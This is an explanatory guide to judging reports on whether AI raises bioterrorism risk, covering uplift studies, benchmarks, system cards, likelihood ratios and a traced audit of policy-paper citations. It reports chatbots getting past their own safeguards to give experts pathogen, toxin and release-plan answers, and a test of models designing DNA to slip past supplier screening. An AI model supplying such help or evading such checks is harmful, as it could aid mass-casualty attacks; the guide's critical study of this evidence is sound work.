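# How to judge reports on AI and bioterrorism risk: telling evidence from advocacy

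## What reports on AI and biological weapons claim, and why they are hard to judge

Think tanks, AI developers, academics and campaign groups publish reports on whether artificial intelligence makes biological attacks more likely. A biological weapon is a virus, bacterium or other organism, or a toxin from one, released to harm people, animals or crops. The United States and the Soviet Union built large stocks of them during the Cold War, but terrorists have seldom managed to use one. The reports examine whether AI could change that, and many recommend a law, a safeguard or a limit on what developers may release.

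Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries that a rented AI would give many malicious but otherwise average people the intelligence they lack, and that sooner or later one of them would use it to kill millions. Those who are less alarmed point out that American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people with the skill to carry out an attack don't necessarily want to.

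*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what exists without it. Uplift on one step can be large while marginal risk barely changes, for example if a chatbot makes people much faster at a step that never stopped any attacker.

### Which AI, and in whose hands

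In this literature, "AI" refers to two kinds of program. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and compose an answer by adding one likely word after another (The New York Times, 2026). Biological design tools learn from biological data. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. Evo, from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, works on DNA. Researchers have used it to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of these viruses were viable in the laboratory.

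*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats chatbots and biological design tools as separate threats. Chatbots could make it easier for people who know little to get the information they need, while future design tools could help someone make a pathogen worse than those in nature. Design tools are of little use to a beginner. A reporter for Transformer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database and could not make sense of the results. But the two threats may not stay separate for long. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects biologists to ask their questions of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a task in many steps), which will run the specialist tools and explain the output in ordinary language.

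How much AI helps depends as much on the user as on the program. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask sharper questions and can tell a good answer from a bad one. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. State laboratories already have so much that they may gain the least in relative terms, but a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A report that measures how much AI helps one group needs further evidence to support a warning about another.

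Answering questions or planning on a computer also differs from physical laboratory work, known as *wet lab* work. Wet lab work requires *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Chan and colleagues cite a study of computer-based tasks in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. They also cite a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, in which access to models did not significantly improve task completion. They warn against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies measure different things.

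### The kinds of report

A policy paper, like the one from CSIS, gathers other people's evidence and uses it to argue for a recommendation. It usually contains no new data, so its evidence can't be stronger than the sources it cites.

Experiments produce data, and the most useful ones compare participants who work with a model to a *control group* that does the same task without it. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. OpenAI ran such a test of GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

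A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the non-profit SecureBio, whose 322 questions ask how to fix problems in laboratory work. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who took the test with a model's help scored 28%, which is evidence against treating a model's score as a measure of what a beginner could do with it.

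When developers release a model, they report their own safety tests of it in a *system card*. These cards often distinguish between *ruling out* a dangerous ability, which means showing that a model lacks it, and *ruling in* the ability, which means showing that the model has it. Newspapers tend to miss this distinction. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training work towards a biological weapon. This did not mean they had ruled it in. Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

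*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey in which the Institute for Security and Technology asked more than 100 national security experts for their judgement. Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. That figure combines people who see an effect today with people who expect one later, so readers cannot tell from it how many hold each view.

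Meeting reports record what a group of invited people discussed. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) held such a meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and one of the institute's staff wrote a paper for participants to read beforehand. Such reports are useful for learning what specialists are thinking about, but they are weak evidence on how large the danger is, because the hosts chose both the guests and the subject.

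### Why the usual checks fail

Claims about AI and biological weapons are hard to check against past events because there are so few. Nobody has yet documented a mass attack that AI made possible, and Batalis puts the number of biological attacks in all of history at less than a couple of dozen, compared with a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project by itself. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges this but still argues that the danger is serious. With so few cases, Batalis says, it is hard to know whether lack of knowledge or something else holds attackers back. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon in 1995, it had managed to make the nerve agent but failed largely at delivering it, so a test of laboratory knowledge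 would have missed the weak point.

Researchers cannot directly test whether AI helps people build biological weapons, because no one may ask volunteers to build one. Instead, they set harmless substitute tasks and draw conclusions about the risk from the results.

Authors have good reason to withhold some of the evidence because it is an *information hazard*, true information that could help someone do harm if published. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared a number of alarming chatbot conversations and judged others too dangerous to share. He may well be right, but readers cannot check whether the withheld answers were correct or whether the same information was available in a library. Governments also keep secrets, and Anthropic has said that restrictions on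 access to information limit its understanding of who the threatening actors are and what they can do.

The high stakes also distort judgement. If an attack would kill ten million people, a yearly probability of one in a thousand means an expected 10,000 deaths a year, while one in a hundred thousand means 100. No existing data can distinguish between these probabilities, though they would justify very different policies. Past alarm is not a reliable guide to whether current warnings are exaggerated or justified. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Bergen (2026) recalls how concerned Vice President Dick Cheney became about a chemical or biological attack after September 11, 2001, and his subtitle includes both "a history of hype" and "the possibility of a dystopian future".

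Many authors also have policy aims. Some want limits on *open-weight models*, whose release cannot be undone because anyone can download their parameters. Others want fewer restrictions on research. A policy aim affects which findings an author looks for and how the summary describes them, but it does not make a finding false.

Evidence about AI models also goes out of date quickly. The laboratory trial of novices used models from mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026. According to Transformer, Anthropic launched what it called its strongest biology model to date that same week. The trial was careful, but by the autumn of 2026 developers had replaced the models it tested several times over. Its results are still useful because they are also evidence about people and laboratories, which change more slowly.

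### Could the answer have been different?

One question does more than any other to sort this literature: could the author's method have returned the opposite answer?

*Science*, as used here, is work whose method could have produced the opposite conclusion, whatever its author hoped to find. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 qualifies because it could have shown a large gain, though it did not. *Advocacy* is writing meant to win support for a policy, and it may or may not rest on good evidence. *Propaganda*, in the narrow sense used here, is advocacy presented as inquiry whose method could not have produced the opposite conclusion. The dispute over which term fits the warnings about AI and bioterrorism dates back to a 2023 audit of their citations.

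Advocacy is not propaganda when it is openly labelled as advocacy. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for a layered defence against AI-enabled bioweapons, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the piece as opinion. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, by an anonymous biologist, accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering and of inviting regulation that would slow the search for new treatments. Both writers could be right, and neither claims to have run a test.

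Writers who interpret every result as support for their view have stopped testing it. Some alarmed writers treat a high benchmark score as proof of danger, but treat a laboratory trial in which AI gave little help as proof that the models were out of date. A sceptic can likewise dismiss the benchmark as only a written test, and dismiss any laboratory success because the virus used was harmless. Each of these responses may be fair in a given case.

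The *likelihood ratio* turns this yes-or-no question into a matter of degree. It is how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable the same evidence is if the claim is false. To use it, a reader states a starting belief as odds and multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking it 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4) that a certain chatbot gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. In the first experiment, a trained biologist questions the chatbot for an afternoon and reports that its answers were frightening. Such a report is 90% likely if the claim is true. It is also 90% likely if the claim is false, because the chatbot can recite textbook material that sounds frightening but doesn't help a beginner. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 0.9 divided by 0.9, or 1, so the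 reader should still think the claim 20% likely.

In the second experiment, novices with the chatbot compete against a control group. If a clear advantage for the chatbot group is 80% likely when the claim is true and 10% likely when it is false, the ratio is 8. Seeing that advantage would raise the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, and belief to about 67%. If the groups came out level, the ratio would be 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22, and belief would drop to about 5%. The experiment is worth running because its result could raise or lower the reader's belief.

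Real evidence seldom comes with such numbers, but asking about both probabilities is still useful. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that in 2023 the scientist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande carried a dozen test tubes into the building next to the West Wing of the White House. They held ingredients that could, if properly assembled, cause a deadly pandemic, and he said that a chatbot had given him the recipe. But Casagrande knew what to ask and could recognise a correct answer, and an expert using a library might have filled the same tubes. Without a comparison of that kind, the demonstration has a ratio not far from 1 for the claim that AI has brought down the barriers for people without his expertise. It is much better evidence for the smaller claim that a chatbot in 2023 would provide such a recipe.

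Sound bites often have the same flaw. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". The same is true of much of biology, with or without AI, so the remark does little to help readers judge how much AI adds to the risk.

### Where expert opinion stands in late 2026

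Experts disagree less about what AI models can do on a computer than about what follows from it. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a set of notes from the University of Virginia, reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that leading systems match or exceed experts on benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led that report, and 100 experts contributed. The notes' author accepts much of it but remains sceptical of its claims about AI "co-scientists". The notes also relay that 23% of the highest-performing biological tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Chan and colleagues trace the second figure to an analysis that examined 57 tools in detail. If both percentages refer to that group, the 61.5% is only eight of 13 tools.

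Chan and colleagues conclude that AI does provide uplift, but mainly on digital tasks, and that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. They add that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with a laboratory test to confirm it. They also cite a dissenting analysis, according to which researchers overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier and trials with novices therefore understate the risk.

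The New York Times published an analysis of the risk in September 2026, which the Greek news site Enikos summarised. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thought today's chatbots had a fairly limited net effect on biological risk, but that models built for biology could change this. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, was more worried. He thought a chatbot offers a malicious user far more than a web search does, because the user can keep asking questions until a problem is solved. He also cautioned against taking comfort from how few attacks there have been, since nobody knows how many plots failed, were stopped or proved too difficult.

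A disclosure by Anthropic the same month set off that round of argument. The company had disrupted five cases in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons, but it said explicitly that it did not consider them evidence that its model Claude had contributed to any imminent threat. Specialists disagreed about the cases. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, saw mostly basic biology in them, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, another Greek report. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virus research, was dismayed by that response and pointed out that the users had tried to hide who they were. He quotes the retired virologist Marc Eloit, who thought that everything in the cases could have been done without AI but that wider access raised the risk of misuse. Esvelt also found no sign of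 an imminent attack but was still very worried.

Wain-Hobson noticed that people with backgrounds in security and public health tended to see danger where academics played it down. If that pattern is general, a survey of national security experts probably draws on a more worried group, and its 70% figure is probably higher than a survey that included academics would find. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, from the magazine's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider present safeguards sufficient. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written by a bioengineering researcher, takes a middle position. It argues that AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that it cannot invent new ones from nothing or remove the need for laboratory supplies.

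## Writing down exactly what the report claims

"AI makes bioterrorism easier" is too vague to test. It could mean that chatbots will discuss dangerous pathogens or that more attacks will succeed, and good evidence for the first claim is weak evidence for the second. People who seem to disagree are sometimes defending different claims. Before checking anything else in a report, a reader should rewrite its main claim as one sentence that leaves nothing unspecified.

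### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim includes a model, a user, a task, a comparison, a date and a probability. Its general form is "There is an X% chance that, by a certain date, certain people using a certain model will do a certain task better than they would with some alternative."

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early experiment from RAND, an American think tank. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, and each team wrote a plan for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. After seven weeks, specialists in biology and security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference chance could easily produce. The full finding is that in the summer of 2023, small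 teams of researchers wrote attack plans about as good with the internet and either of two chatbots as with the internet alone. The finding does not include a probability of an attack, because the experiment did not measure one.

Mouton and colleagues did not name the two chatbots. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked future researchers to name the models they test, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a result holds for other models of the same kind. One of the chatbots refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to Google, so the result covers that chatbot with its safeguards on. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed might have helped its users more.

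Who the user is can matter more than whether they have a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues also gave one of the chatbots to two extra teams in a single scenario. The plan from a team with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots scored 1.25, the lowest of all 15. The plan from a team that knew chatbots very well scored 5.24, the highest. The specialists had judged that plan under a more lenient procedure, which added a little over half a point, a small part of the gap. The chatbot doesn't seem to explain the rest, because the high-scoring team got its biological information mainly from academic papers.

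A comparison can show that one group did better than another without showing that either did well. Anthropic found that experts with PhDs worked faster and wrote better laboratory protocols with its models than with the internet alone, but every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail in a real experiment, according to Hindustan Times. An alarmed writer can quote only the first finding and a sceptic only the second, so the written-out claim needs to include both.

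Claims about the near future often have no date. In December 2025 OpenAI described its model GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. Without a date, no outcome could show that the description was wrong.

Probabilities are rarer still, and a reader who finds one should redo the arithmetic. Mouton and colleagues write that 36 of the 209,706 attacks in the Global Terrorism Database over 50 years used a biological weapon, which they give as 0.0001 percent. The correct figure is about 0.017%, some 170 times higher. They probably added a percent sign to a fraction without multiplying it by 100. Their point still holds, since biological attacks are very rare either way and these killed an average of 0.25 people each. But their count is also hard to reconcile with Batalis's count of less than a couple of dozen in all of history. The two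 counts must define an attack differently, and a probability based on either would depend on the definition used.

### A ladder of claims

Most claims about AI and biological weapons are versions of six basic claims. The table lists these in order of how much evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model states dangerous public information | Transcripts, and a specialist's check that the answers are accurate | Whether the user could have found the same thing elsewhere |
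| 2. The model beats experts on questions | Scores for the model and for experts on the same questions, which the model has not seen before | Whether the model's knowledge helps a person |
| 3. People plan better with the model than with the internet | A control group, and judges who do not know which plans had a model's help | Whether anyone could carry out the plans |
| 4. People do better in a laboratory with the model | A control group that does the same physical work | Whether the product could become a weapon, and whether anyone would use it |
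| 5. More attacks would succeed | Evidence on how many people try, where their attempts fail, and whether AI helps at those points | What to do about it |
| 6. A given policy would prevent those attacks | Evidence that the policy blocks the help and that attackers have no easy substitute | Whether the benefit is worth the cost |

There is plenty of evidence for the first two claims. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for building viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Transformer says the result shocked the researchers who wrote the test.

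RAND's experiment with models from 2023 found no benefit for planning, while Anthropic's tests of much newer models found a clear benefit for experts, though with the errors already described. Both results could be right, since the models, users and tasks all differed.

In the laboratory trial of novices run by the non-profit Active Site, four participants with a chatbot completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' notebooks and chatbot conversations to find out why the chatbots hadn't helped. In one task, 60 participants with a chatbot got as far as requesting materials, and 31 of them then used the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method to join them. Those choices required a computer but no manual skill, so some of the failures came from bad advice rather than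 poor technique. The trial still doesn't support the claim that these chatbots helped novices in a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence than it first appeared that no chatbot could.

There is no direct test of the claim that more attacks would succeed. Hindustan Times notes that publicly disclosed experiments have not shown whether AI can help anyone make a real pathogen, and that no study has examined whether it could help sustain production long enough to make a weapon at scale. A researcher who made weapon components to find out would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention. Anyone who makes this claim has to rely on indirect evidence and assumptions, and should list them. The same goes for the claim that a policy would prevent attacks, which also depends on what attackers would do once the policy was in force.

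The tests are in order of difficulty, but a later test can matter even if a model fails an earlier one. Most tests measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side less well. A model that was useless in the laboratory could still help a group like Aum Shinrikyo with delivery. A model's failure to help in the laboratory therefore makes it less likely that AI will lead to more successful attacks, but doesn't rule it out.

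### How claims change strength

A claim often becomes more sweeping between the data and the headline, usually without anyone lying. Both sides of the debate make these changes, which follow a few patterns.

Writers often treat "could" as if it meant "will". In October 2023, with only preliminary results, RAND told subscribers in *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* that chatbots' answers "could assist in planning" an attack. It added that nobody yet knew whether the answers went beyond what was already online. Three months later, RAND had compared the teams using chatbots with the teams using only the internet and found no difference. The October sentence was still true, because "could" only means that something is possible. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) collected similar headlines, including a warning from Vox that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy".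 They observed that readers who glance at many of these headlines come away thinking that AI is putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wants one. One check is to replace "could" with "might or might not" and see whether the sentence still supports the author's recommendation.

Another common change is to turn a claim about the future into one about the present. Under its headline, Hindustan Times told readers that leading models "are getting better at designing pathogens", but further down, the article reports that biological design tools "could one day" make pathogens more dangerous. Its closest example to a present-day demonstration is a Microsoft team's work on 76,000 altered DNA sequences, none of which the team made to see if they would function. People have also argued over whether a 2023 paper's claims were about existing models or later ones. Rodriguez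 and colleagues are careful to avoid this change. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, and they conclude that a future trial "could find greater uplift". They did not run a trial of whether the 2026 models help novices in a laboratory, so citing them as showing that these models do would misreport their work.

"Not ruled out" becomes "shown" in much the same way. The danger that AI developers could not rule out in 2025 might have had a probability of 2% or 90%. The developers' wording also changes over time, so it is worth following. In February 2026 Anthropic justified the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 by citing the model's "demonstrated capabilities". That claim is stronger than "we cannot rule it out" and needs stronger evidence.

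Some writers describe abilities that a model showed separately as if it could combine them. In one of SecureBio's tests, which Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6, a model had to design DNA that would work and also get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every model managed one or the other, but none could reliably do both. "The models can design working DNA" and "the models can get past the checks" are each fair summaries of that test, but together they falsely suggest that a model can reliably do both at once.

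Sceptics most often go wrong by treating "no significant effect" as "safe". A result is not statistically significant when chance alone could easily have produced a difference of that size. In an experiment with few participants, chance can produce large differences, so a real effect may go undetected. Based on the team scores that Mouton and colleagues published, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. The twelve plans scored between roughly 2 and 5, so an improvement of 0.8 points would be worth knowing about, and the experiment could not rule it out. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledge that unsuitable participants or the study's design could have produced the same result even if the chatbots were dangerous.

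### Reading the headline against the body

RAND's own wording got stronger the further it was from the data. In the results section, Mouton and colleagues called the plans written with and without a chatbot "statistically indistinguishable". In the key findings on the first page, they put attack planning beyond the chatbots' "capability frontier", but noted that they had not measured how far beyond. In its newsletter for policy makers, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), RAND wrote that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". The news site DailyAI then gave the report's title as "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack", a claim that does not appear in the real title.

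Over those four versions, a comparison of twelve written plans became a statement about the risk of attack. Walsh thought RAND's conclusion might be overstated because the experiment tested only planning. He made the same criticism of OpenAI, which wrote about accuracy in "biological threat creation" after testing whether people could find information.

Alarming reports can have the same problem. Brent and McKelvey (2025) state an increase in risk as a fact in their title, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, while in their summary they warn that flawed safety assessments "may create a false sense of security".

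A reader can copy out the strongest sentence from the headline, the press release, the abstract and the results, and compare the four. Any difference usually shows in the verb ("could", "can", "does") and in the noun for what the authors measured ("answers", "plans", "risk"). Where the versions differ, the results section is the authority on what the report found. The other versions show which way the authors or their publisher lean.

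### The chatbot transcripts of April 2026

Dance's New York Times report of April 2026 on chatbots and biological weapons is good for practice because many outlets retold it and its evidence is easy to describe. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, biosecurity experts who test chatbots shared more than a dozen conversations with the newspaper. An AI company had hired one of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, to test a chatbot before its release. In one session, the chatbot gave a way to make a dangerous pathogen resist treatment and a plan for releasing it on public transport. Relman found it chilling that the chatbot was answering questions he had not thought to ask. He would not name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement. Esvelt supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, including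 one in which Claude gave a recipe for a new toxin. Another scientist, speaking anonymously, had asked a Google tool for a laboratory protocol for a virus and said the answer was not fully accurate but could still help someone who meant harm.

SFist reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. Ynetnews gives more specific replies. Google said its newer models would refuse some of the more serious requests, and OpenAI said one of Esvelt's examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between "plausible-sounding text" and what a person would need in order to act.

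The report found that chatbots from three companies, in versions that readers can only partly identify, gave experts detailed and sometimes accurate answers about making and using biological weapons. It didn't compare those answers with what people could find on the internet or in a library, and its only estimate of probability is the experts' view that a major attack remains unlikely. The evidence supports the first rung of the ladder, that models will state dangerous information. It also shows that safeguards failed. One transcript is enough to prove a single failure, and more than a dozen from three companies' products are hard to dismiss as a fluke.

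The transcripts cannot show that people plan better with a chatbot than without one. RAND's interim results in 2023 also consisted of worrying answers, but the comparison that followed found no advantage from using a chatbot. The models of 2026 are far better, so a new comparison might well find an advantage, but someone would have to run it to find out.

The companies' reply has the same gap. Even if every fact in the transcripts was public, a chatbot might still help by finding the facts, putting them in order and discarding the wrong ones. Götting told Transformer that typing in one question is starkly different from trying, probably without success, to search for all the pieces. Again, only a comparison can show whether that difference matters for a would-be attacker. The reply also fits some of the conversations poorly. If Claude's toxin was new, the full recipe cannot have been public,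 though no one has reported testing whether the recipe would work.

Retellings of the story strengthened its claim. Dance's headline was that bots "told scientists" how to make biological weapons, which identifies the users. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) said that chatbots "are quietly teaching how to build bioweapons". That version omits the scientists, and "teaching" implies that somebody learned. An entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), went further and described the tests as confirming "the AI's role in enabling this harm", although no harm had come of them. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views.

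The Times also reported that police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of plotting for the Islamic State and trying to extract a plant toxin. An investigator said the man had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for guidance. This is evidence that a suspected attacker turned to AI, which no test with volunteers can provide. It does not establish that AI got him any further than a search engine would have, and people repeating the story can easily turn "used AI" into "AI made it possible".

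A later Wall Street Journal investigation looked at what ordinary users had asked ChatGPT. According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, experts who read those conversations judged some of the answers accurate and simple enough for someone with only high-school biology to follow. The investigation is better evidence than the April story that people outside the testing community ask such questions. But the experts were predicting that a beginner could follow the answers, and no beginner had tried.

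## Following the citations back to the data

Once a reader has written out a report's main claim in full, the next step is to find out what it is based on. For a policy paper, that mostly means checking the footnotes. A dozen footnotes may all lead back to one experiment, so their number can make the evidence look greater than it is.

### How to trace a claim

Tracing takes patience but not much biology. The reader lists every citation behind the key claim, opens each one and gives it a label:

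- data, if the authors measured something
- argument, if they reasoned from what others had established
- opinion, if they gave a judgement without showing what produced it
- another citation, if the source only passes the reader on to a further source, which the reader then opens in turn

The next step is to compare each source with the sentence that cites it, because a source can be sound and on the right subject without supporting that sentence. Hedges need particular attention, since authors tend to drop them when citing earlier work. Reading only the abstract is not enough, because researchers often put their most candid remarks about an experiment in the methods section.

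The last step is to count the independent sources of data. A company's blog post and a newspaper story about that post count as one source. Two experiments by the same team with the same design provide more evidence than one experiment but less than two independent ones, because a flaw in the design would affect both.

### The audit of 2023

In *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn traced citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, back to their sources. In that paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear in the near future could be too dangerous to release with open weights (their term was "open-source"), at least at first. The dangers they discussed included biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence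 campaigns and surveillance. 1a3orn followed only the biological citations and treated them as a sample of the evidence in the whole field.

Before opening the sources, 1a3orn wrote down what would count as evidence. Under the *substitution principle*, someone who wants to restrict language models because of biological weapons needs evidence that the models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder achieves nothing if an encyclopaedia explains it too. Under the *blocker principle*, they also need evidence that lacking this information is a significant part of what stops people from making biological weapons. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. It takes a separate calculation to estimate how much removing one obstacle changes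 the chance of an attack.

The substitution principle requires evidence at the third or fourth rung of the ladder of claims, where people do better with a model than without it, and the blocker principle requires evidence at the fifth. One commenter thought the substitution principle was badly framed, because small inconveniences deter people, and a model that removes them can increase the risk without revealing anything secret. This correction is fair, since uplift doesn't depend on whether the facts are secret.

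1a3orn sorted the citations into three groups. The first group, background, included two papers on AI chemistry agents that relied on tools and instructions built by experts. It also included a statement that followed a meeting held by Helena Biosecurity, a think-tank project. The statement mostly cited government documents and dealt more with specialised AI tools than with chatbots.

The second group came from AI companies. Seger and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 had been able to re-engineer "known harmful biochemical compounds" in tests before its release. The nearest passage that 1a3orn could find in OpenAI's system card described compounds "that were publicly available online", which, if anything, suggests that the model added little to what was already on the internet. 1a3orn also objected to their account of a tester who connected GPT-4 to several chemistry tools and used it to design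 and order a new molecule. This complaint is weaker. Seger and colleagues left out that the molecule resembled a cancer drug, but they did present the story as an example of what can happen when someone combines a language model with specialised tools.

The citations to Anthropic were to a blog post and a Washington Post article on Dario Amodei's testimony to Congress. Both reported the same judgement, based on tests that Anthropic had not published. Seger and colleagues included Anthropic's caveat that the effects were "likely small today" in one place, but left it out in another, where they wrote that the tests had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks".

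That left two papers by scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) is an overview, with no experiments, of how language models and biological design tools might each add to the danger. Its author expected language models to make existing knowledge and abilities available to more people, but left open how much better they were than search engines at teaching dangerous topics, and described the risks as "still largely speculative". Seger and colleagues cited it when they wrote that capable models could make known biological weapons easier for non-experts to get. The source supports that sentence because it only says "could", but readers who see a citation there will probably expect stronger evidence than a call for further research.

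The other scientific paper, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), did report an experiment. ("Dual-use" means usable for good or harm.) The table labels each source in the audit and shows where its data came from.

| Source cited | Label | Where the data came from |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers on chemistry agents | Data, on a different question | Tests of agents that experts had equipped |
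| OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 | Data, from the developer | OpenAI's tests before release |
| Anthropic's blog post | Opinion | Anthropic's unpublished tests |
| Washington Post article on Amodei's testimony | Opinion | Anthropic's unpublished tests again |
| Helena Biosecurity's statement | Opinion and further citations | None of its own; cites Soice and colleagues |
| *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* | Argument | None of its own; cites Soice and colleagues |
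| Soice and colleagues | Data, without a control group | A classroom exercise |

The eight works contain three sources of data on whether language models help with dangerous biology: OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's tests and the classroom exercise. The exercise is the only one in which people without scientific training tried to use the chatbots. Seger and colleagues also cite one study that 1a3orn did not discuss, in which Urbina and colleagues showed that drug-discovery software could help design chemical weapons. That study doesn't change the count because it involved no language model.

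### One hour in a classroom

The exercise took place in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Soice and colleagues divided students and instructors into three groups of three or four. Anyone with graduate training in science did not take part. Each group had an hour and one computer with GPT-4 and other chatbots to find out how to obtain something likely to cause a pandemic. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices. The researchers based their paper on what the groups reported at the end.

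The chatbots named four viruses and described how specialists obtain and work with them. Occasional refusals did little to hold the groups back, and one group met none. In their abstract, Soice and colleagues took the results to suggest that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists have credibly identified such agents. Later in the paper, however, they acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert in causing a pandemic, and that none of the four viruses was an especially likely choice for doing so. In the methods section they described their work as "a qualitative classroom exercise" and not a set of rigorous experiments.

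The exercise is decent evidence that chatbot safeguards were weak in mid-2023. It can't show that the chatbots helped, because no group worked with search engines alone. Soice and colleagues did not discuss how much of the same information a beginner could have found online. 1a3orn ran a few searches and thought most of it was very easy to find, but one person's impression can't replace a control group.

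Even with three more groups that had only search engines, the experiment would have been too small to settle much, though it could have pointed to a large effect. Suppose all three chatbot groups had succeeded and all three search groups had failed. If chatbots made no difference and three of the six groups were going to succeed anyway, chance would still produce that result one time in 20.

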